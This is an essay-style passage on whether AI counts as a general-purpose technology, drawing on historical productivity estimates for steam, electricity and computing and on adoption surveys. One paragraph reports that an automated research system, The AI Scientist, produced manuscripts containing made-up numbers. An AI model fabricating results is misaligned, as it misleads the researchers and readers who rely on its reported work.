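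Whether AI meets the criterion of having no close substitutes depends largely on whether expensive human labour counts as one. Judging by how Bekar and colleagues classify other technologies, it does not. They accept the three-masted ship even though merchants could also reach the East overland at greater cost. They also say that the computer was clearly a GPT by 1990, when clerks could still have done much of its bookkeeping.

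AI has more trouble meeting the other part of the requirement. By 1990 a large bank or airline could not have run without computers, because it no longer had the clerks and paper files to do the work by hand. A factory owner who had rearranged the machines around electric motors could not easily go back to driving them from a central shaft. Substitutes disappear partly because people reorganise around the new technology and stop maintaining the old one.

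Few employers have gone that far with AI. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, which Baily and colleagues cite, half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. If every AI system stopped tomorrow, search engines and social media would work much less well, while most offices could carry on. AI therefore does not yet fully meet this criterion. It could do so even if the technology stopped improving, as employers lose the staff who know how to do the work without AI.

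### How widely do people use AI, and how far has it come?

Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that AI has many uses but is not widely used, a distinction they take from Bekar and colleagues. AI jobs made up 2.4% of American job postings in the information sector in 2019, and 0.5% or less in twelve of the twenty sectors they list. In a Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning.

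These figures are now out of date. Baily and colleagues report that by May 2026, 31% of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI and related skills, compared with 7% across all sectors. The definition of AI jobs may differ between the two sets of figures, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it.

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. The Census Bureau found about 17% of American firms using AI in March 2026, while McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to who answered. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American firms, most of which are small, while McKinsey mostly hears from large corporations. Both figures can be right if large firms use AI far more than small ones.

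Use is also concentrated in some occupations. Anthropic sorted millions of conversations with its model Claude by the kind of work involved. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the prompts but 3.4% of American employment. Baily and colleagues found that companies in health care, finance and electricity supply were experimenting with generative AI, but that regulation, cost or a shortage of skills often held them back.

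AI has the wide array of applications that the fifth characteristic requires. Both of Bekar and colleagues' definitions also require use across most of the economy, and AI is that widespread among large firms but not among small ones.

AI easily meets the last criterion, that a GPT starts out crude and grows in complexity. In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers had to write the rules for chatbots such as ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a design that lets a model weigh each word against the others around it, and most of today's language models build on it. Through 2024 the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. Vannuccini and Prytkova thought in 2021 that people overestimated AI's progress, since it was still working on tasks set by its pioneers in the 1950s and 1960s. Models now solve competition-level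 mathematics and carry out programming tasks by themselves, so that objection no longer holds.

Like the computer in 1950, machine learning in 2017 was clearly not a GPT, since so few firms used it. In late 2026, people can reasonably disagree about whether it is one, as they could about the computer in the years before 1990. It has most of the characteristics, but many of its users could still manage without it, and most small firms do not use it.

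### Is AI a large technical system instead?

Historians of technology use the term "large technical system" for a network of equipment, companies and institutions. Vannuccini and Prytkova give telecommunications, railways and energy supply as standard examples. "System builders" extend such a network and hold it together. Components that have fallen behind the rest, called "reverse salients", slow its growth. As the system grows, it gains momentum and becomes harder to redirect.

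Much of this fits AI. A few technology giants act as system builders, and a shortage of data or suitable chips can hold back the rest of the system. Vannuccini and Prytkova want regulators to watch who controls the system's parts before it becomes too entrenched to change, which is useful advice whether or not AI is a GPT.

But a large technical system can also be a GPT. Railways and electricity are in the catalogue, and Vannuccini and Prytkova include railways and energy supply among their examples of large technical systems. They treat the two categories as alternatives because they think of a GPT as a stand-alone technology, whereas Bekar and colleagues describe GPTs as evolving systems of many parts that work together.

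Vannuccini and Prytkova also argue that a GPT is delayed because its users need time to reorganise, whereas AI is held up mainly because its producers lack data, hardware and skills. More recent evidence suggests that the delay lies with users. Baily and colleagues consider it an open question whether firms will make the organisational changes that generative AI needs, and they expect companies that were digital from the start to lead. The strongest remaining objections to calling AI a GPT are that it has close substitutes and that its use is shallow, and the six characteristics already cover both.

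### AI as an invention of a method of invention

An invention of a method of invention makes research itself more productive. Examples are the microscope and the process for breeding new varieties of hybrid corn. Vannuccini and Prytkova think AI is closer to such an invention than to a GPT, because a GPT makes innovation more rewarding while AI takes part in innovation. Baily and colleagues think generative AI is both. A technology can be both, since their examples of methods of invention include the printing press and the personal computer, which are also GPTs.

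Baily and colleagues looked for ways generative AI improves observation, analysis, communication and the organisation of research. It can fill in the flawed parts of a telescope image, extract attitudes from large bodies of text, and draft grant applications. Companies can also test a "digital twin", a computer model of a real object or process, before running physical experiments.

Baily and colleagues' statistics are weaker evidence on whether research has become more productive. American patents related to AI rose by about 50% soon after 2018, but many of these may reflect research on AI rather than research done with it. About 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI near words such as "research" or "discover" in their earnings calls, which shows only that executives were talking about it. Scientists sent Claude about seven times as many prompts as their share of employment would predict,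 but the tasks most closely tied to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all prompts. Baily and colleagues had also cited a study that reported large gains in materials science, but they dropped it after the author's university questioned whether it was genuine.

Early attempts to automate whole research projects had mixed results. The company Sakana reported in 2024 that its system, The AI Scientist, could produce a publishable paper for as little as $15. Outside researchers evaluated the system in 2025 and found that five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and that some of its manuscripts contained made-up numbers.

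Baily and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether generative AI can uncover the basic laws of what it studies. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a model to play the board game Othello without giving it the rules, and it still played appropriately in a setting outside its training data. The researchers concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game, but others argued that it relied on rules of thumb.

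Whether AI can find scientific laws itself affects how much of science it could take over, but a tool can make research more productive without finding laws, as the microscope did. The larger gap in the case, which Baily and colleagues acknowledged in 2025, was the lack of credible measurements of how much generative AI speeds up scientific research.

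## What can past general-purpose technologies tell us about AI?

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, who catalogued past general-purpose technologies (GPTs), doubt that GPTs follow any fixed pattern. Many people conclude that AI, if it is or soon becomes a GPT, will take decades to change the economy because steam, electricity and the computer did. Their evidence comes from those three famous GPTs rather than from the whole catalogue.

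### The case that AI will be slow

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts did much of the measuring behind this argument. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), he found that steam, electricity, and information and communications technology (ICT) all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag. The lag was long for steam and electricity.

Crafts estimates how much a technology added to growth by summing two amounts. The first is the growth in equipment that embodies the technology, multiplied by that equipment's share of national income. The second is the efficiency gain in supplying the technology, multiplied by the technology's share of output. A technology can therefore improve quickly and still add very little while it is a small part of the economy. Between 1760 and 1800, British steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from steam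 engines was only about 0.1% of national income, so this growth added just 0.004 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The table's estimates for steam and ICT come from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, and those for electricity come from Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
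|---|---|---|
| Steam, including railways (Britain) | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity (United States) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| ICT (United States) | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Only the electricity figures include gains that spilled over to users, which came when manufacturers redesigned their factories around electric motors. Without those gains, electricity would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year even in the 1920s.

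On these estimates, steam had its main effect about 80 years after James Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. ICT was faster, and by 1974–1990 it was already adding more each year than steam ever did. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

Steam and electricity were slow to have large effects, for different reasons. Steam was expensive. For the same work, a Newcomen-type engine burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's engine 12.5, and a high-pressure engine of the mid-19th century 5. In 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. Electricity's big gains came only after manufacturers redesigned their factories. AI looks more like electricity, since its price has fallen very fast but few firms have reorganised around it.

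Crafts expected AI to take less time than either. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts thought that Western societies had become better at exploiting new technologies because they spend more on research and have more sophisticated capital markets. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, also expects AI to act faster than earlier GPTs if it follows the pattern of ICT. But the article uses the same three technologies and relies on Crafts for the history, so it adds little independent evidence.

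Neither of them uses the full catalogue. Their lags get shorter from steam to electricity to ICT, but three cases are very few to project a trend from.

Crafts's figures also cover the railway, another technology in the catalogue, which added to growth quickly. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and over the next twenty years railways supplied 0.16 of the 0.20 percentage points that steam added to annual growth. Investors funded them heavily, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of Britain's GDP. Customers could also send goods by rail without first redesigning their factories.

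The railway could be seen as a late stage of steam, which had already developed slowly over a long period. AI could likewise be seen as a late stage of computing, because it started with computers, the internet and a great deal of digital data already in place. A forecaster who takes this view could expect a wait closer to the railway's than the long one expected by forecasters who treat AI as a new general-purpose technology and count from its recent start.

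Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, use Crafts's approach to argue that AI will have a larger effect than earlier GPTs. Steam started with almost no share of the economy, and steam-engine production reached 4% of GDP only in the 1860s. AI improves software, which is already about 4% of GDP in some economies. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year to American productivity growth and about 0.3 points to Europe's.

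They also believe the effect has begun. Output per hour in American business grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024, and they attribute half of the increase to software and software research. This is weak evidence about AI, because they count all software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. Their point about shares is stronger. If AI improves an industry that is already large, its effect doesn't depend on a new industry growing first.

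### Can a GPT arrive without a boom?

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar reject the idea that every general-purpose technology (GPT) produces a slowdown and then a surge in productivity. Their clearest example is the laser, which is a GPT by their criteria but did not disrupt the wider economy as most new GPTs have. Bekar and colleagues explain this by how well lasers fitted the existing facilitating structure, meaning the capital, firms, infrastructure and institutions in which people use technologies. People could use lasers without first rebuilding that structure.

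This explanation is plausible, but it makes it harder to see how lasers meet the third of the six characteristics, which requires a GPT to enable technologies that transform the economy. Unless some technology that depends on lasers has transformed the economy, lasers are not a GPT.

The example suggests that larger gains from AI may take longer to arrive. A shop could add a laser scanner to its checkout and carry on much as before. Similarly, a firm can give its staff a chatbot without changing much else, and will probably get a modest gain quickly. It may gain much more if it rebuilds its work around AI, but that will take longer. Economy-wide figures would combine both kinds of gain.

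Early models of GPTs predicted slowdowns and surges, but Bekar and colleagues argue that economists had designed them to. Most of these models assumed, for example, that the economy uses only one GPT at a time, and that everyone recognises a new GPT as soon as it arrives and can foresee its value over its whole life. In 2011, Carlaw and Lipsey instead built a model from assumptions about how technologies develop, then looked at what kind of growth followed.

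Their model has three sectors. A pure research sector produces GPTs, an applied research sector develops uses for them, and a third sector uses the results to make goods. Several GPTs can exist at once and can compete with or complement one another. Nobody knows when the next one will arrive, how productive it will be or whether it will replace an existing one. In each period, people divide resources among the sectors based on the gains they currently expect. Their discoveries then change those expectations, so the economy never settles into steady growth.

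Carlaw and Lipsey ran many simulations and found no consistent link between the arrival of a general-purpose technology (GPT) and a rise or fall in growth. An effect sometimes appeared when several GPTs arrived together or went through similar stages at the same time, or when one was unusually powerful, as electricity probably was. More often, the effects of GPTs at different stages cancelled out. When they stopped new GPTs from arriving in the simulations, growth slowed and eventually ended. Growth revived when new GPTs began arriving again.

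These results show that general-purpose technologies can sustain growth without producing surges, but not how often this happens in real economies. The model also leaves out the rebuilding of the facilitating structure, which Bekar and colleagues list as future work. That rebuilding is the main reason electricity was slow, so the simulations cannot show that AI will avoid a similar delay.

Bekar and colleagues explain how a technology could keep growth going without ever speeding it up. If a firm keeps buying the same machines, each new one adds less than the last, so the return on capital declines. New technology counteracts this decline. The return may still rise, fall or stay level, depending on whether investment or technology moves faster, but it is always higher than it would have been without the new technology.

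Suppose that older technologies are running out of improvements, and that productivity growth would fall from 2% a year to 1% without AI. If AI adds one percentage point, growth stays at 2%, even though AI is responsible for half of it. A GPT can therefore have a long-lived effect that isn't visible in total growth. This reconciles Bekar and colleagues with Baily and colleagues, who think that GPTs affect productivity growth for longer than inventions such as the light bulb do.

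Bekar and colleagues use the same reasoning against Ristuccia and Solomou, who in 2014 found only modest productivity gains from electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou thought all models of general-purpose technologies predict an eventual productivity surge, so they took their finding as a challenge to the whole theory. They concluded that it either describes a class of technologies that doesn't exist or repeats truisms about big innovations. Bekar and colleagues answer that only some models predict a surge. They add that railways, the iron steamship, lasers and biotechnology were not clearly followed by a slowdown and then a surge either.

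Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar are right that modest gains from electricity do not refute their theory, since it never predicted large ones. The charge that the theory is a truism is harder to answer. If growth may surge, slow or do neither after a general-purpose technology arrives, then a forecaster learns very little about growth over the next ten years from knowing that AI is such a technology. The theory still predicts that output will be higher than it would have been without AI, but nobody can observe the economy without AI to check.

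### How often do new GPTs arrive?

One could also use the catalogue to estimate how likely a new GPT is to arrive at all. The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that GPTs arrive at random at a constant average rate, so that the chance of at least one arrival in *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the average number of arrivals per year. Without nanotechnology, which was a forecast, the catalogue has 23 entries over about 11,000 years, so λ is about 0.002. For the twentieth century alone it lists seven, so λ is 0.07.

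| Entries counted | Average gap between arrivals | Chance of a new GPT within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| All 23, over 11,000 years | 478 years | 5% |
| Seven in the twentieth century | 14 years | 83% |
| Three in the twentieth century, after merging related entries | 33 years | 53% |

The first two estimates use the same list and formula and differ only in the period they cover. The arrival rate clearly hasn't been constant. If it had always been 23 per 11,000 years, the chance of seven or more arrivals in any given century would be about three in a billion. So the recent record should get more weight, but how much more depends on why the recent list is so long.

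Innovation probably sped up, since far more people now work on it. But historians also know more about recent technologies and may divide them more finely. The third row of the table divides technologies less finely, merging the automobile, the airplane, the computer and the internet with the older power sources they depend on. That leaves biotechnology, mass production and lean production, and the chance falls from 83% to 53%.

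GPTs are also hard to date. Bekar and colleagues say that a GPT rarely has a single definitive date of arrival, and that any start date in a study must be somewhat arbitrary. If a forecaster in 1950 had given an 83% chance that a new GPT would arrive by 1975, nobody could say for certain even now whether the computer became one in time, because people still disagree about when that happened.

These percentages also don't give the chance that AI in particular will succeed, because the catalogue leaves out the candidates that failed. The list of successes would look the same whether a typical promising candidate had a 25% chance of succeeding, with three failures for each success, or a 90% chance, with only one failure in ten.

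Bekar and colleagues give only one example of a failed candidate, the hydrogen fuel cell, and they say only that it has not become efficient enough "to date". One example is not enough to estimate a failure rate. A large share of big companies also use AI, so it has passed the point at which the fuel cell stalled. Technologies that spread as widely as AI has and then faded would be a more useful comparison, but the catalogue has none.

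### Could AI fall outside the class?

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, thinks AI might not be the same kind of thing as electricity or the railway, though all these comparisons assume it is. Garfinkel argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that electricity and the digital computer suggest its effects will be broad but gradual and uneven. But if AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, Garfinkel would call it a revolutionary technology, and its closest parallels would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

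Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) made a similar distinction in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, shortly before chatbots became popular. They proposed three levels of change, all irreversible in practice.

- **Narrowly transformative** AI would change one part of society, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative** AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
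- **Radically transformative** AI would change life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the 2005 book more directly than Crafts or Kishtainy do. They adopt its definition of a GPT and match eight entries from its catalogue, from steam to the internet, to five waves of technological change since 1770. They also borrow its idea of a "productivity bonus", a pervasive rise in productivity, and treat this as a key sign that AI has reached the middle level. This is risky because Bekar and colleagues hold that a GPT need not produce a surge in productivity, so AI could change most of life without appearing to have reached that level.

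The catalogue does not separate the general-purpose technologies that set off revolutions from the rest. It includes the domestication of plants, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone believe set off the agricultural revolution. They also suggest that steam set off the industrial revolution, though they note that historians disagree. A forecaster who wants precedents for radical change therefore has at most one or two entries to use.

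The Industrial Revolution was also slow to raise productivity growth. Crafts estimates that British total factor productivity grew only 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831 and 0.75% a year from 1831 to 1873. Crafts argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered because it made invention more productive, which raised growth in the long run. If AI does the same for research, this precedent suggests a lasting acceleration in growth that might be hard to notice for several decades.

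A better reason to expect AI to be different is that earlier GPTs always needed people. Kishtainy describes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on how machines took over some tasks but also created new ones that people did better, such as the work of engineers and telephone operators. People also had to invent uses for each GPT and reorganise their firms around it, which took time. An AI that could do the new tasks, the inventing and the reorganising would remove much of that delay.

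AI that could do people's work would also undermine Bekar and colleagues' explanation of why growth fades without new general-purpose technologies. Adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains partly because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could also do the people's work, a company that built more machines would be adding workers too, and the gains need not shrink. None of the 23 technologies in the catalogue could do this, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if AI could.

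### What would still slow AI down?

Kishtainy doubts that even very capable AI would bring unlimited growth, because so much of the economy is physical. AI would have to learn to cut hair, poach eggs and soothe crying toddlers. Kishtainy cites the economist William Nordhaus, who devised tests of whether an economy was approaching such growth and found that most of the conditions were far from met.

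The work left to people can limit how much AI raises output. If AI took over half of the human work that goes into everything we produce, at no cost, and people still did the other half at the same speed, output per hour of human work would double. It would then stop rising until AI took over more. How strong this objection is depends on how long AI remains unable to do the physical half. Robots that could do most of it would remove the bottleneck, though someone would still have to build them in large numbers.

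Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity also depend heavily on how many firms adopt it. Haskel (2025), in *AI and Productivity*, breaks down an estimate by Acemoglu in which wages make up about half of costs, AI could affect 20% of that work, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of the affected tasks within ten years, saving 27% on each. Multiplying these figures and dividing by ten years gives a productivity gain of about 0.06% a year. If firms automated all the affected tasks, the gain would be about 0.27% a year. OECD researchers expect a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points a year in the United States, according to the Canadian research group CSLS.

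As Haskel points out, Acemoglu leaves out any effect AI might have on scientific research. His estimate is therefore a reasonable reply to someone who expects office software to transform the economy, but not to someone who expects AI to replace researchers.

The Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms were using AI in March 2026. That is high compared with steam, which made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock some sixty years after Watt patented his engine. But the Census figure counts firms whose staff only use AI to draft an occasional email, whereas a mill owner who had bought a steam engine depended on it every day.

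British productivity figures are mixed too. In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, manufacturing and administrative services, which both use AI, made the expected positive contribution to productivity growth. Finance and insurance made a negative one, although the industry is large and has adopted AI heavily. Statisticians may be measuring its output badly, or other problems may have outweighed the gains from AI. Industry totals alone cannot show which explanation is right.
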